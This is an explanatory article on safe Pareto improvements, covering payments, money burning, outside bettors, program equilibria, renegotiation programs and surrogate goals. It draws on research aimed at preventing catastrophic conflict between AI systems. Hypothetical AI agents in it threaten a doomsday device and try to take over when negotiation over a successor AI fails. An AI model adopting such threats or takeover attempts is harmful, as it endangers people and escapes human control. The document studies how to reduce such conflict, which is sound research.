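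| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

Neither player's payoff falls in any row, and both players gain in two rows. The new game is isomorphic to the original game with Concede removed, so players should choose the "dare" card if they would have dared in the original and the "swerve" card if they would have swerved.

The players promise to crash with probability 5/12 when both choose "dare" because this keeps their incentives the same. In the original game, daring is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other has less than a 1/6 chance of daring, and the new payoffs keep this threshold. If two "dare" cards gave each player 3 instead of −2, daring would be worthwhile unless the other was certain to dare. A player who would have won 5 might then face another "dare" card and get only 3.

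Instead of actually crashing, the players could both swerve, which gives each of them 3, and then each destroy 5. The incentives would be the same, and a court would probably find it easier to enforce a promise to destroy money than a promise to crash.

With payments, the players need to consider only total payoffs, because they can divide any total up to the game's maximum however they like. In this game, the maximum total is 8, and the surviving outcomes have totals of −18 and 6. A safe improvement always exists when every surviving total is below the maximum, because the players can add the same small amount to every payoff.

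Payments can help even if nothing has been eliminated. Take Chicken without Concede, but let Player 1 win 6 instead of 5 when only Player 1 dares. That outcome has the highest total, 7, so its payoffs can't change. But 6 is Player 1's best payoff, so the players can raise all of Player 1's other payoffs towards it while leaving Player 2's unchanged:

| Cards | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
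| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

For example, when only Player 2 chooses "dare", Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves, and Player 1 pays 4 to Player 2. The payment changes the payoffs from (6, 1) to (2, 5).

When a surviving outcome does have the highest total, a safe improvement exists only if some player gets the same payoff in every surviving outcome with that total. That payoff must be the player's best or worst among the surviving outcomes, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff. Linear programming can again find the best improvement quickly. The theory assumes that players can transfer payoffs without loss and always have enough to pay.

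### Why would anyone burn money?

Suppose the players in Chicken with Concede can't pay each other but can publicly destroy some of their own money. This can let them improve an outcome while keeping their incentives the same, even though destroying money never makes a player richer.

Without payments or burning, token games can't safely improve this game. When only Player 2 dares, the payoffs are (1, 5), which are efficient and so must stay the same. Player 1 also has payoffs above and below 1. A formula that leaves 1 unchanged but raises the payoffs on one side would lower those on the other. So none of Player 1's payoffs can change.

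Player 2's payoffs could still rise, because 5 is Player 2's best payoff and the others could move towards it. The obstacle is the crash. Player 1 has to keep getting −9 there, and every lottery that gives Player 2 more than −9 also gives Player 1 more than −9. If Player 1 can burn the extra, the players can do this:

| Cards | Original payoffs | Payoffs with burning |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −9, −5 |
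| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 2.14 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 3, 3.57 |

In the first row, the players crash with probability 2/3 and otherwise both swerve, so each averages −5. Player 1 then burns 4 units of payoff. The players produce the second and fourth rows with lotteries between the outcome where Player 2 concedes and the outcome where only Player 2 dares.

This is a safe Pareto improvement because Player 2 gains and Player 1 doesn't lose, but Player 1 has little reason to pursue it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that in any two-player game where token games without burning can't help, adding burning can help at most one player.

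### Selling the surplus

In ordinary Chicken, the payoffs are (−9, −9) if both drivers dare, (5, 1) or (1, 5) if one does, and (3, 3) if neither does. The three outcomes without a crash each have a total payoff of 6, the highest possible. Payments can't produce a safe improvement, because each driver's payoff differs across these three outcomes, which leaves no room for change.

The drivers could agree never to crash and to each give up 12 as a fine if both cards are "dare". In that case, both would swerve and get 3, but the fine would leave each with −9, as before. This keeps their incentives the same and leaves them with 24 to give away. They can't keep it, because a less painful result would encourage them to dare.

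Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell the 24 in advance:

1. The drivers create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both choose "dare", and nothing otherwise.
2. They sell it to an outsider, called an outside bettor, and agree to split the price equally whatever happens.
3. They choose their cards, swerve or dare as they promised, and make the payments.

The price raises every payoff by the same amount, so the new game is isomorphic to the old one. The new game is a safe improvement at any positive price. If the bettor expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 2/3, and each driver receives half of that, 1/3. If the bettor's expectation is right, each driver's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3, the most both can get, since the highest total payoff is 6.

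The bet works like insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. The bettor may lose money and needs some idea of the probabilities, but the drivers don't. Outsiders have no stake in the original game, so they have no reason to exaggerate their expectations to bargain for a better outcome.

The scheme still needs safeguards. If the drivers could make other commitments before the sale, they might try to raise the price by promising to dare more often. A bettor who could influence the drivers would want them both to dare. Each driver might also learn something from the price about how the other is likely to play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding the price and holding the money in escrow until the game is over.

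A safe improvement of this kind exists in nearly every game that isn't constant-sum (one where all outcomes have the same total payoff). If a bettor considers exactly the surviving outcomes possible and will pay something for any contract with a positive expected value, the scheme fails only if all surviving outcomes have the same total payoff and no eliminated outcome has a higher one. The scheme works in the Demand Game because war has a lower total payoff than peace.

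Even if no outsider will estimate the probabilities, two separate groups of players can swap contracts. If the first group's cards call for a crash, the second group receives the surplus, and vice versa. No player can end up worse off, and a group gains whenever the other group's cards would have led to an outcome below the highest total.

### How often does each method work?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared the methods on random two-player games in which both players had the same number of actions, from three to nine. They generated 50,000 games of each size and drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they looked for the safe improvement with the largest average gain in the players' total payoff, treating all outcomes that survived elimination as equally likely.

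They tested altered objectives alone and with two additions. One let principals give representatives several copies of the same action, with different payoffs for each copy. The other let principals pay each other. They also tested simple safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are agreements on a single outcome or lottery.

The gains below are averages over all the games, with a gain of zero where a method found nothing:

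| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Simple agreement with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Altered objectives | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Altered objectives with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 |
| Altered objectives with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token games | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
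| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

Payments made token games about five times as likely to help, but only about doubled the success rate of altered objectives. One reason is that token games with payments can work without eliminating any actions. In large random games, few actions dominate others, so methods that depend on elimination can rule out few actions.

Of the improvements from token games with payments, 71 percent helped only one player. When the method worked, it raised total payoff by about 0.33 on average, compared with 0.65 for altered objectives.

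Elimination matters for the other methods too. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also crossed out actions that a random mixture of other actions strictly dominates, the success rate rose from 6.4 to 8.5 percent for altered objectives and from 46.3 to 51.6 percent for token games with payments. The overall pattern was similar when they drew the payoffs from a normal distribution instead.

Finding suitable altered objectives is NP-complete, but a standard search was fast enough for games of this size. The low success rate therefore reflects how rarely random games contain a better copy of themselves. Real conflicts may contain such copies more often, because their payoffs aren't independent. For example, two countries that can fight over a desert can usually also argue over it, and the same side may prevail either way. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which methods need special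 payoffs than about how many real disputes each method could improve.

The results also suggest that altered objectives have the advantage of giving players less to disagree about. In 97 percent of the games where altered objectives could help, both players preferred the same safe improvement. For token games with payments, this was true in only 37 percent of the games where both players could gain, because payments also give the players something to divide.

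## Would each side agree to a safe improvement?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves no principal worse off, but each principal decides only for itself. In the Demand Game, each parliament made its instructions conditional on the other's so that neither country would disarm alone. A principal that trusts the other side to sign may still worry that the other side will bargain harder afterwards, or may hold out for a different SPI that suits it better.

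### Instructions that refer to each other

Suppose each principal writes its conditional instruction as a computer program, and each program can read the other before it chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium among such programs.

The standard example is for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Preston McAfee described a version of it in 1984. The program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If mutual cooperation pays each principal 3 and mutual defection pays 1, the choice between this program and one that always defects looks like this:

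| | Cooperate only with a copy | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate only with a copy** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both principals submit the copy-only program, each gets 3. If one switched to any other program, the other's program would defect, and the principal that switched would get at most 1. With Sen's Assurance Game preferences, the representatives still had to choose between two equilibria, but here the submitted programs determine the outcome.

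Oesterheld and Conitzer add a command that tells a representative to play a given game as well as it can. Both parliaments in the Demand Game could then submit the same instruction: "If the other instruction is identical to this one, play the unarmed game with the new objectives. Otherwise, demand the desert with an army." If Bobbesia submits something else, it faces an armed demand, and its best reply is to raise an army and hold back, which yields 0. Under the shared instruction it would have received 0, 1 or 2, however the commissions played, so it can't gain by deviating.

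Their Theorem 1 generalises this example. Every SPI can be the result of a program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each principal at least its minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The reasoning is short:

1. Each program carries out the improvement if the other programs match it, and otherwise holds the deviating principal down to its minimax payoff.
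2. The improvement gives each principal at least its default payoff, which is at least its minimax payoff, so nobody gains by deviating.

The condition on the default is sufficient, but not always necessary, for the new instructions to be an equilibrium. Each country's minimax payoff in the Demand Game is 0, so a default that always led to war would fail the condition. But the new instructions would still be an equilibrium, because they never give either country less than 0.

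The programs can also be contracts or laws instead of software. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention employment contracts that refer to each other, and joint contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed. Countries negotiating over the climate could pass laws that bind them only if other countries pass matching ones.

Theorem 1 doesn't determine which equilibrium the principals will reach. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Demand Game, Aliceland could order its commission to demand the desert with an army, and Bobbesia could order its own to arm but not demand it. Aliceland would get 2 and Bobbesia 0, and neither would gain by changing its order. The copy-only test is also fragile, since two parliaments that wrote the same policy in different words would go to war.

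A program equilibrium also doesn't help principals who guess wrongly about each other's programs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé illustrate this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* with two AI assistants that have to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

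Suppose each principal expects the other's program to insist on its principal's favourite slot but give in to a program that never compromises. Each principal's best reply is then to submit a program that never compromises. If both do, the meeting doesn't happen, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because neither principal told its program to use what it read.

### Demanding more when conflict is cheap

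DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes two agents negotiating over the values of an AI that will succeed them. Agent A plans to demand a 50 percent share whatever happens. Agent B plans to demand 80 percent and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If they fail to agree, each will also try to take over.

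The demands add up to 130 percent, so the device goes off. Suppose each percentage point is worth 1, the device leaves each agent with −100, and a struggle without the device is worth 20 to each. An agreement not to use the device would then be an SPI, because it would replace −100 with 20 and change nothing else.

However, B might not make the same demand once it knows about the agreement. Suppose B can either ask for 50, which A is sure to accept, or ask for 80 and risk a refusal. If B gets −100 from a refusal, asking for 80 is worthwhile only if A is more than 83 percent likely to accept. If B gets 20 from a refusal, a chance above 50 percent is enough. Economists call this effect moral hazard, as when people take less care of a car because they have insured it.

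The agreement is an improvement for any fixed pair of demands, but it could still leave both agents worse off by changing what they demand. If each would have asked for 50 without the agreement and asks for 80 with it, they get 20 each instead of 50.

The commissions in the Demand Game had no such temptation, because their new objectives made a harmless clash as bad for them as war. But the parliaments knew the clash was harmless, so a parliament that expected the new instructions to apply might appoint a more belligerent commission than it would otherwise have dared.

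### Bargain first, renegotiate afterwards

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program, which its principal would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones.

1. Read the other program. If it isn't a renegotiation program, run the default program against it.
2. If it is one, work out what would happen if the two default programs met.
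3. Apply the replacement rule to that outcome. The replacement must be at least as good for both sides.
4. If the other program's rule gives the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the default program would have done.

In the example, A's program still demands 50 percent and B's still demands 80 percent, so the demands clash as before. If both programs then propose a struggle without the device, the agents struggle without it and each gets 20. If only one is a renegotiation program, or if their proposals differ, the device goes off.

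The outcome is still bad because the agents fight over something they could have shared. But A hasn't had to accept less than 50 percent, and B hasn't gained a larger share by threatening to use the device.

Each agent also seems able to adopt such a program safely without knowing what the other will do. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the agent gets what its default program would have got. If the proposals match, it does at least that well. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to do worse by turning its program into a renegotiation program. They assume that an agent that expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

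The proof also requires each player to be certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. A program that demanded 50 percent from most opponents but 95 percent from anyone with a renegotiation program would violate this assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible when the renegotiation program treats the punisher the same way its default would have.

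### What counts as bargaining as before?

A renegotiation program keeps its default demand, but it can't stop its principal from choosing a higher default demand in the first place. The other side may therefore agree to renegotiate only if it believes that this hasn't happened. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two conditions it might impose:

- *Participation independence:* the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
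- *Foreknowledge independence:* the agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that the other side wouldn't take part.

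Suppose, for example, that A is sure B would accept a demand for 50 and thinks B is 80 percent likely to accept a demand for 60. As before, a refusal leads to 20 if both agents renegotiate and −100 if they don't.

| What A expects B to do | A's average from demanding 50 | A's average from demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly take part | 50 | 52 |
| Take part with 95 percent probability | 50 | 50.8 |
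| Certainly not take part | 50 | 28 |

If A thinks B is 95 percent likely to take part, it writes a program that demands 60. The program makes this demand of everyone, so A satisfies participation independence. But A would have demanded 50 if it had known that B wouldn't take part. If B does stay out, A has created a one-in-five risk of catastrophe that it would have avoided by demanding 50.

Participation independence gives B a simple reason to take part, because A would demand 60 from B whether or not B did. Renegotiation programs meet this condition automatically if the agents choose them independently. The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled, although some researchers consider it important. It would ensure that an agent's plan to use SPIs does no harm if the agent meets others who refuse to use them.

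Foreknowledge independence could be hard to achieve in practice, because people make many decisions long before any negotiation. Oesterheld imagines handing his resources to an AI in 20 years, with instructions that make threats less harmful. He points out that it would be a problem if expecting this protection changed many of his decisions in the meantime.

### Disagreeing about the replacement

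Even if nobody raises their demands, the sides may want different improvements. In the Demand Game, the new instructions replaced war with a clash worth 1 to each country. The parliaments could instead agree that Aliceland gets the desert whenever both commissions demand it, for payoffs of (2, 0), or that Bobbesia does, for (0, 2). All three outcomes are better than war for both countries, so all three improvements are safe. If each parliament insists on the version that favours its country, their instructions won't match, and war is possible again.

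Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. A replacement that seems neutral may not solve it. For example, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe countries that replace a war over territory with a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. But if two countries each expected to win, they would want different lotteries.

One side could accept whatever SPI the other asked for, provided no further safe improvement was possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer briefly suggest something similar. This would avoid war, but it would reward whichever side was more stubborn, and it wouldn't help if both were stubborn.

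DiGiovanni and colleagues make a match more likely by letting each program list a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed beforehand selects a shared outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

The principals must use the same selection rule, but they have less reason to fight over it because any hard bargaining they could do through the rule can also be done through their lists. For example, if the rule always favours A when there is a choice, B can leave A's favourite outcomes off its own list, so that the overlap contains only the outcome a different rule would have selected. Choosing a rule is therefore more a matter of coordination than of dividing the prize.

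### A limit on how much each side can lose

The lists might still not overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues look for replacements that a player can always offer without ending up worse off, however hard the other side bargains.

Suppose A and B can divide the prize of 100 in any way. The efficient outcomes are the divisions that waste nothing. Among these, A's worst payoff is 0, when B gets everything, and B's worst is also 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs, (0, 0), the Pareto meet minimum. In a simple division like this one, each player's payoff in the pair is what that player would get by conceding everything.

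Now suppose the default programs would set off the device, leaving each agent with −100. Each agent adds the following outcomes to its list:

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds** | Anything from 0 to 100 | 0 |
| **B adds** | 0 | Anything from 0 to 100 |

These additions overlap only where both payoffs are 0. Even if the agents agree on nothing else, they can replace payoffs of −100 each with payoffs of 0 each.

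This offer carries little risk for A because it gives B no reason to hold out. If B refuses every division A likes, B gets 0, the same as it would get by giving A everything. An offer of 30 would be riskier because B would then have a reason to remove from its list any division that gave it less than 30, and A might miss a chance to get 90.

The outcomes A adds must depend on what would otherwise have happened. For example, the lists might already overlap at an outcome worth 60 to A and −20 to B. If both agents always listed (0, 0) as well, the selection rule might choose it, and A would lose 60. Here, A should add only outcomes that give B 0 and A at least 60.

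According to their Theorem 3, a player expects to do at least as well by making these additions as by not making them. If everyone makes them, nobody gets less than their worst efficient payoff. The players don't have to agree on a particular SPI beforehand or correctly predict each other's programs. They must make the additions whenever they expect to do equally well either way. Also, if the lists gain outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the previous result, the selection rule must not leave anyone worse off.

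This guarantee is useful when surrender is much better than conflict, as in the example, but it can be worthless when surrender is worse. In the full Demand Game, the efficient outcomes include one country invading an unarmed neighbour, with payoffs of 5 for the invader and −5 for the neighbour. Each country's worst efficient payoff is therefore −5, which is lower than the −3 it would get from war.

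DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee anything better in bargaining problems, even if the players renegotiate many times and must make some progress in every round. Suppose there are ten rounds, and A believes that B will gradually concede until A can have 99. A then has no reason to offer B more than 1 in total, or a tenth of a point per round. If B has the same belief about A, both gain a little each round but finish with 1 each, when they could have had 50 each.

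### What the guarantee assumes

Each player must be certain that the others won't punish it for making the additional offers. If A adds them, B may respond only by adding outcomes of the same kind to its own list. This assumption seems reasonable if B studies A's program closely, because B gains nothing by penalising an offer that doesn't hurt it. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out that B might rely on cruder information, such as whether A uses SPIs at all, to avoid being manipulated by the details of A's program. B might then demand more from everyone who uses SPIs.

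The agenda also identifies a flaw in the published program. The program makes its fallback offer to any opponent with a similar program, even one that bargains harder because of the offer, so the opponent has little to lose by doing so. The obvious repair is to withdraw the offer from any opponent that responds this way. The agenda says this repair seems straightforward but still needs a formal check.

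The players must also choose their programs independently. In practice, one side may commit first and announce its choice, hoping to influence the other. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous choice, but the researchers haven't fully checked this.

Delays between making a commitment and verifying it can also cause problems. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent before either discovers what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the other had already made an incompatible demand, but that promise would give the other a reason to make one. A renegotiation program doesn't back down, so it doesn't create this incentive. But an agent that has irrevocably committed to a demand without a provision for renegotiation can't add one later.

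Finally, the players must be able to verify how each other's programs would behave in situations that never arise. Suppose A and B both renegotiate, and B wants to confirm that A would still have demanded 50 percent if B had refused to. B can't learn this from A's behaviour, because B never refuses, so it has to read A's program and work out what A would have done.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that their model is idealised. In it, players can read each other's source code exactly, recognise a renegotiation program when they see one, and know each other's payoffs. A short legal contract might come close to meeting these conditions, but a neural network whose developers can't be sure what it is optimising would not.

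### Better than the default, but is it best?

Even if the parliaments could overcome all these difficulties, they would face another problem, which Oesterheld has pointed out and the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. An SPI is better than the default instructions, but it may not be better than every other option a principal has.

Likewise, an action that dominates another isn't necessarily the best one available. In the Demand Game, Aliceland's parliament can choose among at least three instructions:

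- Play the original game as well as possible.
- Play the unarmed game with the new objectives, if Bobbesia does the same.
- Demand the desert with an army, whatever Bobbesia does.

The second instruction, the SPI, is safer than the first, however the commissions would have played. The third gives Aliceland 2 if Bobbesia holds back and −3 if it doesn't. If Aliceland expects an average of 1 from the SPI, it will prefer the third instruction whenever it thinks Bobbesia is more than 80 percent likely to hold back. The SPI's advantage over the first instruction doesn't affect this choice.

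Oesterheld considers splitting the decision into two steps, where a principal first adopts the SPI and then decides whether to make other commitments. The order matters because a commitment made before adopting the SPI might rule it out.

Renegotiation programs offer another answer, because a principal can use any program as the default inside them, including an order to demand the desert with an army. Aliceland could submit this order together with a rule that replaces war with the harmless clash. If Bobbesia's program has the same rule, Aliceland gets 2 when Bobbesia holds back and 1 when both countries make demands. A principal can therefore add renegotiation to whatever program it would otherwise have chosen and expect to do at least as well, if the assumptions about punishment hold.

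But this makes the aggressive order much more tempting. Without renegotiation, Aliceland had to be more than 80 percent sure that Bobbesia would hold back, but with it, any chance that Bobbesia will hold back makes the order worth more than 1 on average. So before agreeing to renegotiate, Bobbesia has good reason to ask whether Aliceland would have given the same order if war had still been possible.

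## Can an added goal draw threats away from what you value?

Renegotiation programs help only if both sides use them. A principal that expects threats may be able to protect itself on its own, by giving its representative an extra goal that the principal doesn't value. The hope is that threateners will target this surrogate goal instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

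Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice adds a term V to her utility function U, which makes her dread the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob believes that she now maximises U + V, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her.

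Baumann doubts that people could easily change their own goals this way and mainly has advanced AI systems in mind. People's anger when someone burns their country's flag may be a human parallel, though Baumann calls this debatable and presumes that nobody planned it.

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 10 from a principal (the target), whose representative gives in 60 percent of the time. If the representative refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat, perhaps to protect its reputation. When an ordinary threat is carried out, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 5. With a surrogate threat, the target loses nothing and the threatener loses 4.

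| | Gives in (60%) | Refuses (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary threat: threatener** | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| **Ordinary threat: target** | −10 | −100 | −46 |
| **Surrogate threat: threatener** | 10 | −4 | 4.4 |
| **Surrogate threat: target** | −10 | 0 | −6 |

The threatener gains 0.4 by switching to the surrogate threat, and the target gains 40. The target still gives up 10 as often as before, so the surrogate goal only removes the damage when a threat fails and doesn't prevent extortion. It also can't deflect someone who has another reason to do the damage, such as a rival who would profit from ruining the target's business.

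### Treating a harmless threat as a real one

In the example, the representative gives in equally often to both kinds of threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a policy concession-equivalent, meaning that for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against what it really values. The definition also specifies a cost ratio, which is the threatener's cost of carrying out the ordinary threat divided by its cost of carrying out the surrogate one. In the example, this ratio is 1.25. A threatener that fully trusts the policy prefers the surrogate threat whenever the ratio is above 1.

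A new goal is one way to produce such a policy, but it may have side effects. A representative that truly hated platinum spheres might spend its principal's money buying up platinum. Concession equivalence concerns only how the representative responds to threats, so it could keep all its old values and follow a rule of responding to any threat to make a sphere as it would to a threat against its principal's life.

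If the representative's goals change, Baumann suggests adding a goal about something so rare that it hardly ever matters. Another option is a dormant goal, which makes the representative care about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. The representative would then need to tell threats from ordinary trade, which can be difficult. For example, a supplier who says "pay me or I'll stop delivering" may be doing ordinary business.

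With a dormant goal, the target could choose a surrogate threat that it would like the threatener to carry out. If the threatener responded to a refusal with a charitable gift worth 10 to the target, the target would average −2 instead of −6. If the goal were always active, the representative would always oppose such gifts. Baumann considers this version especially fragile.

Even a simple rule may be hard to keep to, because refusing a surrogate threat costs the principal nothing. If the representative gives in to surrogate threats with probability q, the threatener averages

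10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4.

The threatener averages more from a surrogate threat than the 4 it gets from an ordinary one only if q, the chance that the representative gives in to surrogate threats, is above 57 percent. If the representative gave in to them 55 percent of the time, the threatener would go back to ordinary threats, and the target would average −46 again.

### Convincing the threatener

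Suppose the threatener suspects that the surrogate goal is fake, and that a representative faking it would never give in to a surrogate threat. The threatener will then make a surrogate threat only if it is more than 95 percent sure that the goal is real. If a surrogate threat cost only 1 to carry out, 76 percent would be enough. A higher cost ratio thus compensates the threatener for the risk that the goal is fake. If the threatener still doesn't believe the goal is real, the target is no worse off, as long as the representative responds to ordinary threats as it did before.

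In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann describes a conflict between making the goal believable and keeping it from affecting ordinary behaviour. We often infer what people value from what they do, and someone who keeps avoiding danger evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal affects behaviour only under threat, so a threatener may never see any sign of it. The target could spend money on the goal to show that it is genuine, but surrogate goals are partly meant to avoid that kind of waste.

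Once the target has adopted the goal, it has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns of it can exploit it. Baumann therefore thinks it would be easier to announce the change before making it. AI developers could also build in the goal from the start and make the system's goals transparent, or let a threatener run faithful simulations of the system. This would be hard with today's opaque neural networks.

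Surrogate goals might still be easier to verify than renegotiation programs. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether a target could show that it has changed its representative's goal and handed over all decisions. The target might then not have to prove how the representative would have bargained in other circumstances.

The target may not know what each threat would cost the threatener. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this by letting the costs of the two threats vary independently around their averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threatener knows both costs and makes the threat that costs less. The two sides divide the gains from a deal using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula. If the threat is fully credible, the threatener's demand rises by half of what it saves by using the surrogate threat.

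| Average saving from the surrogate threat | Chance that it is the cheaper threat | Average increase in what the target pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.00 |

Suppose the threatener carries out its threat 40 percent of the time, and an ordinary threat does 100 units of damage. Raising the average saving from 2 to 4 then spares the target about 3 units of damage but raises its payments by about 1. If an ordinary threat did only 10 units of damage, the same change would spare the target 0.3 units and still raise its payments by about 1. The case for a surrogate goal is therefore strongest when an ordinary threat would do a lot of damage.

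A threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about an unfamiliar goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) shows that the threatener may then keep threatening the original goal even if the surrogate looks like the better choice on average. In one case the paper considers, the threatener does very badly if it picks a goal the target barely cares about. If it knows how vulnerable the original goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate could easily be off by a factor of 2.7, the surrogate must be more than 2.7 times as vulnerable on average to attract the threat.

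### More threats and larger demands

More profitable threats may attract people who would otherwise have left the target alone. Suppose preparing either kind of threat reduces the threatener's payoff by 4.2. An ordinary threat, which earns 4 before this deduction, is no longer worthwhile, but a surrogate threat, which earns 4.4, is. The surrogate goal then lowers the target's average payoff from 0 to −6. But each deflected threat saves the target 40 and each new one lowers its payoff by 6, so the target still gains overall unless it attracts about seven new threats for each one it deflects.

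Surrogate threats may also lead to larger demands. Suppose the chance that the representative gives in falls by 4 percentage points for each unit demanded, so that it is 60 percent for a demand of 10. The threatener's best demand is then 10 with an ordinary threat, 10.5 with a surrogate threat that costs the threatener 4 to carry out, and 12 with one that costs 1. The target's average loss rises only from 6 to 6.09 or 6.24 under these surrogate threats, because the representative refuses larger demands more often.

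Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should be as close as possible to threatener-neutral, meaning it leaves threats as attractive as before. A threatener-friendly change encourages extortion. A threatener-hostile change, such as a commitment never to give in, may provoke threateners into punishing the target to discourage such commitments. They would aim the punishment at the target's original goals, since the target doesn't yet care about the surrogate goal when deciding whether to make the change.

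Neutrality is hard to maintain when circumstances change. If platinum became scarcer and the surrogate threat cost 6 to carry out, the threatener would average 3.6 and go back to ordinary threats. Baumann suggests a rule that selects a suitable surrogate for each situation. This is fairly easy when the surrogate threat is to burn money. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses this surrogate in its experiments. If someone could spend $100 on advertisements attacking the target, the representative treats a threat to burn $100 as equally bad.

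If carrying out either threat lowers the threatener's payoff by the same amount, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat against the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the representative could also give in less often to ordinary threats. If carrying out either threat lowered the threatener's payoff by 5, and the representative gave in to ordinary threats 55 percent of the time instead of 60, the threatener would average 3.25 from an ordinary threat and 4 from a surrogate one. But if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, the target's average payoff would be −50.5 instead of −46.

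### Threatening both goals

The threatener could also make both threats at once. It would lose 9 if it carried out both, so making both is better for it than making the surrogate threat alone if doing so raises the chance of a concession above 71 percent. At 80 percent, the threatener's average payoff would be 6.2 and the target's −28.

The surrogate should therefore be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could attack both goals by killing her. Baumann also recommends a surrogate with no upper limit, such as a dislike of platinum spheres that grows with their size, so that a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere. Suppose a surrogate threat twice as large also works 80 percent of the time, and carrying it out lowers the threatener's payoff by 8. The threatener then averages 6.4, better than making both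 threats, and the target averages −8.

Threats that affect several people are harder to deflect. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, but a threat to make a sphere works only on Alice. If her relatives all have different surrogate goals, Bob may prefer the death threat because it lets him extort money from the whole family at once. If they all share one surrogate goal, a distant cousin might pay because of threats that would otherwise have concerned only Alice.

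Baumann's solution is to match similar original goals with similar surrogates. Everyone would have to agree on how to do this, and some people might gain by choosing a different surrogate.

### Will the target stay as cautious as before?

In 2021, Vojta Kovařík objected that the usual framing is unrealistic, because it assumes that targets otherwise behave as if surrogate goals didn't exist. A target that knows it is protected might choose a tougher representative. Suppose it can choose one that gives in to both kinds of threat 60 percent of the time or one that gives in 40 percent of the time. The threatener's average comes first:

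| | Ordinary threats | Surrogate threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives in 60% of the time** | 4, −46 | 4.4, −6 |
| **Gives in 40% of the time** | 1, −64 | 1.6, −4 |

The tougher representative is worse for the target against ordinary threats but better against surrogate ones. If the target expects surrogate threats and chooses the tougher representative, the threatener gets an average of 1.6 instead of 4. A threatener that foresees this may insist on making only ordinary threats. If it can convince the target of this beforehand, the target will choose the milder representative, and the averages will return to 4 for the threatener and −46 for the target.

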